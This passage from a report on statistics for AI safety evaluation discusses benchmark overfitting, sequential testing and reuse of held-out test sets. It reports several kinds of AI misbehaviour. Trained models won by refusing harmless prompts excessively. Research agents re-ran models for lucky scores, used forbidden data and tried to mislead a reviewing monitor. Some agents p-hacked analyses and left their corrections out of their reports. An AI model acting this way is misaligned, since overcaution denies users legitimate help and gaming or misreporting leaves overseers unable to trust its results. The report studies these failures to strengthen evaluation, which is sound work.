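Refusing more requests was an easy way to score well. On HarmBench, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless prompts, while the check required 58%.

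### High scores and audit results

Even with several benchmarks, a higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard, 100 times each. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and a higher audit score is worse.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
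| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner did no better than the method from the middle of the leaderboard, though the margins of error allow for it being anywhere from about 0.7 points better to 1.1 points worse. Chen and colleagues say that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the gains had stopped or only slowed. For both failures, though, the method from the middle of the leaderboard had already achieved nearly all the improvement measured in the audit.

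The deception method at the 1st percentile made the model significantly worse in the audit than it was before training. But the method must have improved every scored benchmark, because otherwise its overall score would have been zero.

Two further campaigns accepted only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the winner scored higher on the benchmarks than the ordinary campaign's winner but did worse in the audit, barely beating the untrained model. On power seeking, the two winners had similar benchmark scores, but the surprising method did far better in the audit. The benchmark scores therefore poorly predicted which of two good methods was safer.

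### Re-running for a lucky score

After each campaign, a monitor searched the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious case. They flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent reasoned that another try was worthwhile because "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The other 13 cases involved forbidden training data or attempts to mislead the reviewing monitor.

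Only the re-runs succeeded. One repeated a method that already worked well and reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported method. Averaging a model's repeated scores, instead of counting only the best, would remove much of the incentive to re-run.

The 2.4% does not measure how much luck affected the leaderboard, because an agent can also get another chance at a lucky result by changing a minor setting and retraining. This breaks no rule and looks the same as what an honest researcher does.

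The agents, the monitors and the auditor were all Claude models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that AI systems' outputs may be more correlated than people's because the systems share weights, data and training. It also expects agents' mistakes to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Approval by both a monitor and an auditor may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

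### When the audit becomes the target

In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues used the audit itself as the score to improve. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its task was to reduce all ten failures at once by changing only the training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65% in the audit, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

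The seven-point gap probably understates the difference between the two models. The 65% is the best of more than 50 scores, so luck may have raised it. The agent was also aiming for a high score on this audit, so the audit, unlike the one Kutasov and colleagues used, could not show whether an improvement was confined to the test. A released model has to behave well in many situations that the audit does not cover. Comparing the models on an audit the agent had never used would be much more informative.

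Some features of the experiment make a spurious success less likely. An audit of ten failures is harder to exploit than a single benchmark, and Chen and colleagues rejected versions that more often refused harmless requests or seemed to recognise that they were being tested.

Similar experiments on two large open models show how much such checks can affect the final score. Twelve agents spent a week on each model. The highest-scoring version of GLM-4-32B reached 48 on a scale where 100 is perfect but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 22, and every version that scored between 22 and 48 failed the refusal check.

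Even that winner barely passed. Its measured rating for excessive refusal was 1.047, above the limit of 1.024, but it passed because its 95% confidence interval just reached the limit. The winner for the other model, Qwen2.5-72B, passed by a margin of 0.001. When agents search through hundreds of versions, the highest-scoring one that passes is likely to have barely passed, and may have done so partly because of a lucky measurement.

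Developers also need to know how often an audit misses real faults before they can interpret its score. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposed scoring auditing agents on a standard set of test models, such as ones in which researchers have planted hidden aims, so that developers could measure whether a new auditing tool helps. In the discussion that followed, Richard Ngo objected that a bad measure is worse than none because it misleads researchers. Marks agreed with that principle but thought this measure could be a good one. Ryan Greenblatt supported the proposal but worried that planted faults might differ too much from the kinds of misalignment that concern him most.

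### P-hacking by AI research agents

Agents that run a campaign may also analyse its results, which exposes them to forking paths. Researchers have mostly studied this with social science data rather than safety tests, but the analysis choices are similar.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 datasets from a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked AI agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" from each. The agents could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, which participants to include and the details of the statistical model. A single planned test would be significant 5% of the time.

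| Agent | Main finding was significant | Significant findings for which the agent calculated a correction | Significant findings with the corrected value in the report's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 96% | 10% |

Most agents knew they had run many tests and calculated a correction for it, but they seldom reported the result in their opening paragraphs. The corrections were also unreliable, because the agents counted only the tests they had run. As Gelman and Loken argued about human researchers, the tests an analyst would have run on different data matter too.

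How much agents p-hack depends heavily on the model and the request. Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for the most statistically compelling finding in real data on minimum wages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always declined to choose a finding for being statistically compelling, and its choice of analysis did not depend on the result. GPT-6-Luna reported its original analysis 1.7 times as often when the result looked favourable as it did overall.

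In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first but diverged as the agents searched, and the choice of which result to report widened the gap. AI reviewers found no major error in 86% of the analyses, so checking each report separately would not have revealed the problem. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the immigration result with the AI model used in the original study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the effect disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, so findings about one generation of models may not apply to the next.

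In two other studies, agents showed more restraint. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two agents to look for the defensible result that best fitted a hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but in 5 of 20 runs one agent used a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two results was significant. Without the instruction, it used that rule in 1 of 20 runs.

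*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents wrote whole papers about AI. The researchers read the code and the raw model outputs and found no significant cheating. The agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results instead, although 7 of 11 people had predicted p-hacking or cherry-picking. Two projects are too few to show how often agents behave this well.

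Agents do have one advantage over human analysts, which is that a researcher can reset them and run them again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct an agent's p-value. They draw many smaller samples from the data and calculate the agent's chosen test on each. They then let a fresh copy of the agent analyse these samples without knowing about the first analysis. Let u be the original p-value, a₁ the share of samples with p-values of u or lower in which the agent chooses the same analysis again, and a₀ the share among the other samples. The corrected p-value is

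u·a₁ / [u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀].

If the agent's choice does not depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. For GPT-6-Luna's analysis of minimum wages, a₁ was 12.6% and a₀ was 7.2%, which raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trials with no effect, the method reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. The method also reduced power. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a real effect that a planned test would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test detected it about half the time.

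A developer could use this method when an agent analyses stored test results, but replaying a whole training campaign would be expensive. Each agent cost Chen and colleagues roughly $4 an hour. At that rate, 240 replays of a 48-hour campaign with five agents would cost about $230,000, excluding training. Many replays would also end with a different winning method, leaving few matches to calculate a correction from.

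Replaying the agent also cannot correct for the researcher's choices in writing the prompt. The correction assumes the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data and did not change it afterwards. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares rewording a prompt until a model gives the desired result to p-hacking.

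## Sequential tests that allow repeated looks

A developer who checks a growing sample ten times at the usual 5% threshold can have a false positive rate of 19%, because that threshold is meant for a single look. Sequential tests use stricter thresholds that keep the overall rate at 5%. Some require the developer to schedule the looks in advance. Others let the developer stop after any prompt, for any reason, but usually need a somewhat larger sample.

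### Planned looks with stricter thresholds

Group-sequential designs, which test the data after each planned batch, come from clinical trials. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. In 33 trials, they had analysed the results partway through, but most had no rule for when to stop. Pocock proposed fixing the number of looks in advance and using the same strict threshold at each. To keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, a result at any look counts as significant only if its p-value is below 2.94% with two planned looks, 1.58% with five or 0.75% with twenty.

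Pocock reanalysed one lymphoma trial as if it had five planned looks. The final p-value was about 4%, which would have been significant in a trial with a single analysis but was above the 1.58% threshold. Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

O'Brien and Fleming proposed a different rule in 1979, with very strict early thresholds and a final one close to 5%. Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, give both rules in terms of the standardised test statistic Zₖ at look k of K equally spaced looks. Pocock's rule stops when Zₖ ≥ c, and O'Brien and Fleming's when

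Zₖ ≥ c√(K/k),

with c chosen separately for each rule to give the desired overall error rate. The table shows the resulting p-value thresholds for five looks, as listed in *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols*. The Haybittle-Peto rule simply requires a p-value below 0.1% until the last look.

| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% |
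| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.0005% | 0.13% | 0.85% | 2.28% | 4.17% |
| Haybittle-Peto | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

These thresholds are for two-sided tests, which test for a difference in either direction. In the running example, the developer only wants to show that the failure rate is below 8%, so a one-sided test is enough. The University of Washington's *SISCER Mod13 Day2* gives Pocock's one-sided threshold for five looks as 1.69%. If the developer looks after every 40 prompts, the version passes with at most 1 failure in 80 prompts, 3 in 120, 5 in 160 or 7 in 200. It cannot pass at the first look, because even 40 prompts with no failures give a p-value of 3.6%. An unchanged version has less than a 4% chance of passing at one of the five looks. A single test of 200 prompts at the 5% level would allow 9 failures instead of 7.

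With stricter thresholds, a trial needs more patients if it runs to the end, but it can often stop sooner. Pocock calculated both effects for trials with 90% power. With five looks, the maximum sample is 21% larger than in a trial with one analysis, but the average sample is 31% smaller if the treatment has the expected effect. This average reduction is 22% with two looks and only 33% with twenty, so Pocock saw little reason to plan more than five.

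The O'Brien-Fleming rule has a smaller maximum sample size because it uses little of the allowed error early on. In a reanalysis of a myeloma trial, *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* found that a design of this type needed 702 patients, versus 838 for a Pocock-type design.

Both rules assume evenly spaced looks. Lan and DeMets removed this restriction in 1983 with alpha spending, where alpha (α) is the allowed false positive rate. The tester fixes a function in advance that says how much of α the trial may have used by the time a fraction t of the planned data has arrived. Stallard and colleagues describe two common choices. One behaves much like Pocock's rule,

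α ln(1 + (e − 1)t),

and the other much like O'Brien and Fleming's,

2[1 − Φ(z/√t)],

where z is set so that the function equals α at t = 1. With an α of 5%, the Pocock-type function has spent 3.1% halfway through the trial and the O'Brien-Fleming type only 0.6%. A computer works out the threshold for each look from the amount newly available to spend.

The looks can then come at any time, as long as their timing does not depend on the results. A developer who adds a look because the last result was close to the threshold breaks this condition.

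*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian stroke trial that used alpha spending. The trial stopped after 174 of the 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, when the p-value was 0.004, below the threshold of 0.0125. By then 221 patients had enrolled, and the estimated benefit was almost the same when the researchers included them all.

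Ciolino and colleagues also point out that stopping early because a treatment looks hopeless does not raise the false positive rate, though it reduces power. A developer can likewise abandon a version after a bad start without adjusting that version's threshold.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that needs no schedule. The tester chooses two failure rates in advance, p₀ for the null hypothesis and p₁ for the improvement, and updates the ratio of their likelihoods after every prompt. After n prompts with x failures, the ratio is

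Λ = (p₁/p₀)ˣ × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻ˣ.

The version passes once Λ reaches (1 − β)/α and fails once Λ drops to β/(1 − α), where β is the acceptable chance of failing a version that has improved to p₁. Testing continues while Λ is between these thresholds.

If p₀ is 8%, p₁ 4%, α 5% and β 20% in the running example, the thresholds are 16 and 0.21. Each clean prompt multiplies the ratio by 0.96/0.92, or about 1.04, and each failure halves it. The version can pass after 66 clean prompts or fail after three failures in a row.

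Wald's approximate formulas give an average of 145 prompts for the test if the true rate is 4% and 82 if it is 8%. The actual averages are somewhat higher, because a failure can push the ratio well below the lower threshold. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 230 prompts. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates has a smaller average sample at either of the two chosen failure rates.

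A single run can take much longer than the average, however, and the test has no maximum sample size. A pass is evidence that the failure rate is below 8%, not that it has fallen to 4%, since a version that fails on 6% of prompts would pass about a third of the time.

Wald's thresholds keep the error rates only close to the chosen levels. For a strict limit on false positives, a developer can use the threshold of 1/α (20 when α is 0.05) from the Bayesian tests described earlier and drop the lower threshold. The likelihood ratio then works as an e-value.

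### E-values and Ville's inequality

An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. You can think of it as the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis on each new result. If the null hypothesis is true, the odds are fair or worse, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the null hypothesis is false.

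The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the null hypothesis is true,

P(the e-value ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose that many gamblers each start with $1 and stop as soon as they have $20. Their average final wealth cannot exceed $1, so at most 5% of them can reach $20, even if all the others lose everything. The threshold of 20 therefore works even if the developer checks the evidence after every prompt.

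Suppose a developer wants to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more. The developer bets on a rate of 0.2%, so each clean prompt multiplies the evidence by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is

0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1,

so the bet is fair. At any higher rate the developer loses money on average, so the guarantee covers the whole null hypothesis.

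Without any failures, the evidence reaches 20 after 373 prompts, since 1.00808³⁷³ is just over 20. A fixed test needs 299 prompts. Each failure divides the evidence by five, and the developer needs about 200 more clean prompts to make up for it.

With the e-value, the 74 extra prompts let the developer continue testing after a failure while keeping the overall false positive rate at or below 5%. A fixed test doesn't allow this. If a developer plans a fixed test of 299 prompts and finds one failure, the version has not passed. Extending the sample to 473 prompts, the number needed for a fixed test that allows one failure, raises the overall false positive rate to 7.6%.

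A developer can also combine evidence from separate batches. If a second team tests the same version on fresh prompts, the developer can multiply the two e-values, even if the team ran its test only because the first result was promising. But the product has to include every batch, even those with disappointing results.

### Choosing what to bet on

The e-value is valid whatever rate the developer bets on, but a poor choice wastes prompts. The table compares three bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 1% or more.

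| Rate bet on | Clean prompts needed | Extra clean prompts per failure | Average total if the true rate is 0.2% | Average total if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | A failure ends the test | Often never passes | Usually never passes |
| 0.2% | 373 | 200 | 620 | No steady progress |
| 0.5% | 595 | 138 | 820 | 1,940 |

Betting on 0% gives the same result as the fixed test, because one failure reduces the evidence to zero. Betting on 0.2% works well if the model is that safe, but if the true rate is 0.5%, the gains from clean prompts and the losses from failures almost exactly cancel.

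A developer who is unsure which failure rate to bet on can split the starting money, putting half on 0.2% and half on 0.5%. This is valid because the average of two e-values is also an e-value. A version with no failures then needs 429 prompts, and the e-value still tends to grow if the true rate is 0.5%. The developer can also update the bet as results arrive, provided they set each bet before seeing the next result.

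The same idea can compare two versions whose failure rates are both unknown. The developer gives them the same prompts and counts only those on which exactly one version fails. If the new version is no better, it comes out ahead on at most half of these on average. The developer can bet that it will come out ahead on three in four, multiplying the evidence by 1.5 for each counted prompt where the new version comes out ahead and by 0.5 for each one where it fails. Suppose the old version alone fails on 6% of prompts, the new one alone on 2%, and both on another 2%. The failure rate has then fallen from 8% to 4%, and the test needs about 290 prompts on average to detect the improvement.

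Bets can also produce a confidence interval. The developer runs a separate bet against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates whose e-values have not reached 20. The resulting series of intervals, called a confidence sequence, has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every look. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

### Evidence about several versions

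A developer cannot use e-values to carry evidence from one version of a model to the next. Suppose version one answers 300 prompts without a failure, giving it an e-value of 11. The developer then retrains, and version two answers 73 prompts without a failure. Multiplying the two e-values gives 20, but this product tests the hypothesis that both versions fail on at least 1% of prompts. Rejecting that hypothesis means only that at least one version has a failure rate below 1%. Version two's own e-value is 1.8, and a version with a 1% failure rate would have a 48% chance of answering all 73 prompts without a failure.

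Each version therefore needs its own test, which gives the campaign another chance of a false positive. To limit the total, the developer can divide the 5% error budget among the versions. If nobody knows how many there will be, version j can receive the share

6/(π²j²)

of the budget. These shares add up to 1 over an endless series of versions, so the chance of ever passing a bad version stays at or below 5%. This holds even if the developer designs each version in response to earlier results, as long as each test uses fresh prompts.

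The table applies this rule to the bet on 0.2%.

| Version | Allowed false positive rate | Evidence needed | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 33 | 435 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 132 | 607 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 822 | 834 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 3,290 | 1,007 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 82,247 | 1,407 |

The number of prompts needed rises much more slowly than the required evidence, because each clean prompt multiplies the evidence by a constant factor. Version ten needs about 100 times as much evidence as version one but only 2.3 times as many prompts. A developer who commits to at most ten versions can instead give each one an error allowance of 0.5%, so that every version needs 659 clean prompts. This takes fewer prompts from the third version on, but leaves no error allowance for an eleventh version.

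A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of passes that are false. This makes no difference in a campaign that ends at the first pass, because the share of false passes is then either 0% or 100%, and its expected value is the probability that the campaign ends with a false pass.

Controlling the false discovery rate helps when a developer makes many claims at once. Suppose the developer tests one version separately for 50 kinds of misbehaviour. Dividing a 5% error budget equally among the claims would require an e-value of 1,000 for each, or 859 clean prompts. To control the false discovery rate at 5%, the developer can accept k claims if each has an e-value of at least 50/(0.05k). If 40 claims qualify, the threshold is 25, which takes 400 clean prompts per claim.

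But on average, up to 5% of the accepted claims may then be false, or about two in 40. That may be acceptable for a list of problems that people will keep monitoring. If a single false claim could lead to the release of a dangerous model, dividing the budget is safer.

### Using fewer judged answers

Two methods from 2026 apply confidence sequences to language models and try to reduce the number of answers that a person or expensive judge must score. *CELEUS* (2026) starts with a large pool of test items and works as follows:

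1. The developer runs the model on the whole pool. A much smaller model helps to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong.
2. The program chooses the next answer to score at random, favouring those where it expects the estimate to be furthest off. Every item keeps some minimum chance of selection.
3. The program uses the score to correct the overall estimate. It gives more weight to items that were unlikely to be chosen, so that the uneven selection does not bias the result.
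4. It updates a bet against each possible error rate and stops when the 95% interval is five percentage points wide.

The table shows the median number of scored answers needed on three ordinary benchmarks covering film review sentiment, general knowledge and news topics. The middle column is for a simpler version of *CELEUS* that chooses items with equal probability and does not use the small model.

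| Benchmark | Standard e-value method | Simpler version | Full *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer scored answers than the standard one, but the simpler version achieved most of this saving. In a simulation, the *CELEUS* intervals missed the true value 2% of the time. The intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier method, missed it 16% of the time, although their miss rate was supposed to be at most 5%. Cer-Eval used the same data to group the test items and to calculate the interval.

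For safety tests, the savings may be smaller than these figures suggest. *CELEUS* reduces the amount of scoring, but the model still has to answer every item in the pool. The method also widens its interval to account for chance in which items the pool contains. This adds about 1.1 percentage points to the width with the 68,221 items in SST-2, but it would add 6.6 points with 2,000 items, so the interval could never shrink to five points, even if the developer scored every answer. Even a five-point interval would be of little use for deciding whether a failure rate is below 1%.

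Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results on the same questions to predict which questions a new model will get right. A wrong prediction makes the interval shrink more slowly but does not make it invalid. In a campaign, the developer could use the results of earlier versions the same way.

They compared four ways of choosing questions on simulated models with 500 questions each. No method was best in every case, and choosing questions uniformly at random often did about as well as the others. The intervals shrank more slowly when the new model differed from the earlier ones. This could limit the benefit in a safety campaign, since a successful round of training is supposed to change which prompts the model fails on.

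Hsu and Shekhar warn that their practical algorithm does not guarantee valid intervals in general, because it tests only a grid of possible scores. Their results are therefore a better reason to try random sampling first than to adopt a more complicated method.

### Adaptive audits

An adaptive search for weaknesses does not estimate an average failure rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the null hypothesis that the model meets a minimum score in every group of inputs above a certain size, which was 5% of all inputs in the experiments. The auditor can choose any such group, draw a random case from it and bet that the model will score below the minimum. If the null hypothesis is true, this bet is not profitable on average, however the auditor chooses the groups.

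In the simplest version, the auditor bets on one fixed score below the minimum, as in Wald's test. The most powerful version in the experiments adjusts the predicted score as results arrive. It also spreads the money over different starting times, because an auditor may need many attempts to find a weak group.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language model that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The minimum acceptable rate was 83%. The automated auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones and usually needed fewer cases than auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance.

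Some audits reached a conclusion after about 20 cases, which is possible when the auditor finds a large weakness. For an auditor who already knew about the 58% category and bet on that score, the evidence would reach 20 after about 20 cases on average. Showing that failures are rarer than 1% takes hundreds of prompts because each prompt without a failure provides little evidence.

The method can also conclude that a model has passed an audit. For this, Zhou and colleagues test a second null hypothesis, that the auditor will find a weak group within a set number of cases and keep choosing weak groups from then on. They prove that no valid test can provide useful evidence against this hypothesis before that number is reached. After that, good scores count as evidence that the auditor's strategy has failed to find a weakness.

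A model may pass because the auditor is poor, not because the model is robust. In experiments with planted weaknesses, poor auditors often missed them. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass indicates a robust model only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that exists, and only as the number of cases grows without limit. A developer can use this method to confirm a suspected failure quickly, but a pass from an auditor of unknown ability is weak evidence of safety.

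### Frozen models and stated sampling

All these guarantees apply to one frozen model and one judge. If the developer changes the weights, the system prompt or the temperature during the test, the later results come from a different system.

The guarantees also depend on how the developer chooses the prompts. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, separates the mix of prompts a claim is about (the target mix) from the mix used in the test. The two mixes can differ if the developer weights each result by its category's share of the target mix divided by that category's share of the test. If a category makes up 1% of real use but 10% of the test, each of its results gets a weight of 0.1. Categories that are rare in the test but common in real use get large weights, which can make the interval much wider.

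A guarantee for the overall mix does not cover each category separately. Hait calculates that, in a simple case with J equally important categories, using a separate interval for each category requires at least J times as many prompts to reach the same overall conclusion.

Keeping test prompts fresh is the hardest condition to meet in a long campaign. If a model version has trained on its test prompts, the bet is no longer fair, no matter how many of them it answers without failing.

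## Keeping a test set held out over many rounds

Writing new test prompts for every version takes a lot of work, so developers often want to reuse old ones. The harm from reuse depends on how much earlier results have influenced later versions.

### Three roles for test data

A developer can sort test prompts into three sets:

| Set | What its results may influence | What the developer sees during the campaign |
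|---|---|---|
| Development set | Training data, settings and ideas | Prompts, answers and scores |
| Selection set | The choice among versions | Scores, or only which version did best |
| Final test | The published claim and the decision to release | Nothing |

A prompt set's role depends on how the developer has used it, whatever it is called. Suppose the developer reserves 200 prompts as a final test, and version five fails on 14 of them. If the developer rejects that version and retrains, the set becomes a selection set, because the developer used its result to help decide which version to keep. If the developer then reads the 14 bad answers to see what went wrong, the set becomes a development set.

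Once a test set is no longer held out, it cannot become held out again in the same campaign, but it can still show whether old failures have come back. The automated researchers' audit lost its independence in the same way when an agent received the audit score as its target.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A developer who only rejects version five learns much less about the test set than one who reads the version's failures. The theory of adaptive data analysis quantifies how much such feedback matters. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) considers an analyst who asks many questions about one random sample, such as "What is this version's failure rate?" The analysis is adaptive if the answers influence later questions, as when a developer designs version seven after seeing version six's score.

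If the developer fixes all m versions before testing any of them on n prompts, the chance that any score is wrong by more than τ is at most

2m × exp(−2nτ²).

This formula requires about 1,200 prompts for 10 versions, and only 2,100 for 1,000 versions, to keep every score within five points of its true value with 95% confidence. It no longer applies once the developer reacts to the scores, because later versions then depend on which prompts happened to be in the test set. The table shows how the required number of prompts grows in the worst case at a fixed accuracy, ignoring minor factors.

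| How the developer chooses the m questions | Answers | Prompts needed grow in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance | Exact | log m |
| One at a time, reacting to each answer | Exact | m |
| One at a time, reacting to each answer | With random noise added | √m |
| In r batches, reacting after each batch | From a special algorithm | r log m |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how exact scores can mislead. A contestant submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score at least half, and combines them by majority vote. The kept submissions agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The table gives the expected scores on a test of 200 questions, but all of these entries would score 50% on new questions.

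| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 55% |
| 100 | 59% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 89% |

A developer could unintentionally do something similar by testing a hundred small changes to the training data and combining all the ones that seemed to help.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls access to a held-out set. It compares that set with data the developer can see freely, which in a safety campaign could be the development set. For each version, the program does the following:

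1. It calculates the failure rate on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it reports the rate on the development set.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out rate with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, meaning that replacing any one prompt would hardly change the probability of any answer. The developer therefore cannot learn enough about individual prompts to tailor a version to them.

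Dwork and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 held-out cases with random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. An analyst who used an ordinary held-out set both to choose 500 variables and to test the resulting classifier measured an accuracy of over 63%. With Thresholdout, the classifier did not overfit the held-out set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four percentage points.

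A safety test of a few hundred prompts is far too small for the formal guarantee. The theorem requires about 4.5 million prompts to test 20 versions with errors of at most five points at 95% confidence, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's constants for direct use, and their experiment used a threshold of four points with less noise than the proof requires.

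Even those settings work poorly for a small safety test. With 200 prompts in each set and a true failure rate of 8%, the two rates would differ by more than four points about 12% of the time by chance, and each such difference would use up some of the budget. The program would also report 4% for a version that failed on 4% of the development set and 7.5% of the held-out set.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions, in which contestants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Kaggle, a competition website, mainly limited how often people could submit. It also rounded scores, but only to five decimal places, which did not protect against the voting attack.

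The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so a contestant learns nothing from small differences. In simulated attacks on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became less accurate with every submission, while the Ladder's error stayed small. On 1,785 real entries from a photo-rating competition, the two methods produced almost the same ranking.

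For k submissions and n test cases, the Ladder's worst-case error scales as (log k/n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for exact scores. But with 20 versions and 200 prompts, even with the best step size, the theorem guarantees only that the reported best score is within about 53 points of the true best score.

Blum and Hardt also offer a practical version that sets the step to one standard error of the difference between two entries, about two points in the running example. They call this test a heuristic because a single comparison would pass it by luck roughly 15% of the time.

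The Ladder also protects less well when a test reports several results, as safety tests usually do for different harms and for excessive refusal. Different weightings of these results can favour different versions, so more submissions count as a new best and reveal information. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. The attack produced a false winner in 49% of trials on average when the attacker learned only of new records in the overall score, and in 95% when the attacker saw the full results of every entry that no earlier one had matched on all criteria. These attacks used 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

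### Returning only pass or fail

A developer can protect a small test better by releasing even less information about its results. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told AI research agents only whether each model had beaten the best so far, which is one bit of feedback per model. On all eight datasets, these agents did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores.

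A series of yes-or-no answers has a limited number of possible histories, and each new model depends on the test set only through the answers so far. The developer can therefore treat the reused test as a list of planned tests, one for each possible history, and divide the error budget among them.

If a campaign stops at the first version that passes, the only sequence of results that leads to version twenty is nineteen failures in a row. Dividing a 5% error budget equally among 20 versions is then enough, even if all of them face the same 200 prompts. To rule out a failure rate of 8%, the developer has to allow at most 5 failures per version, instead of the 9 allowed in a single planned test. A version with a true failure rate of 2% would then pass 79% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4% only 19% of the time. The guarantee fails if the people or programs designing the next version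 receive any information about the results beyond pass or fail.

Some campaigns continue after a success and keep each improvement as the new starting point. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, developed a method called REUSE for this case. It compares the new version with the current one on the same prompts, reports only whether to accept it, and divides the error budget among all possible histories. The smallest improvement it can reliably detect is about

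√(2d × ln(2/δ)/n),

where d is the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two versions fails, and δ is the error allowance for that comparison.

Suppose only the old version fails on 6% of prompts and only the new one fails on 2%, an improvement of four points. With one candidate per round, REUSE needs roughly 500 prompts to detect this improvement in the first round and 1,600 in the tenth if it has already accepted three versions. Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a forest-classification task with 200 rounds and test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 cases. Up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements, compared with none for REUSE, and the final systems were about equally good.

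### Large test sets that survived heavy reuse

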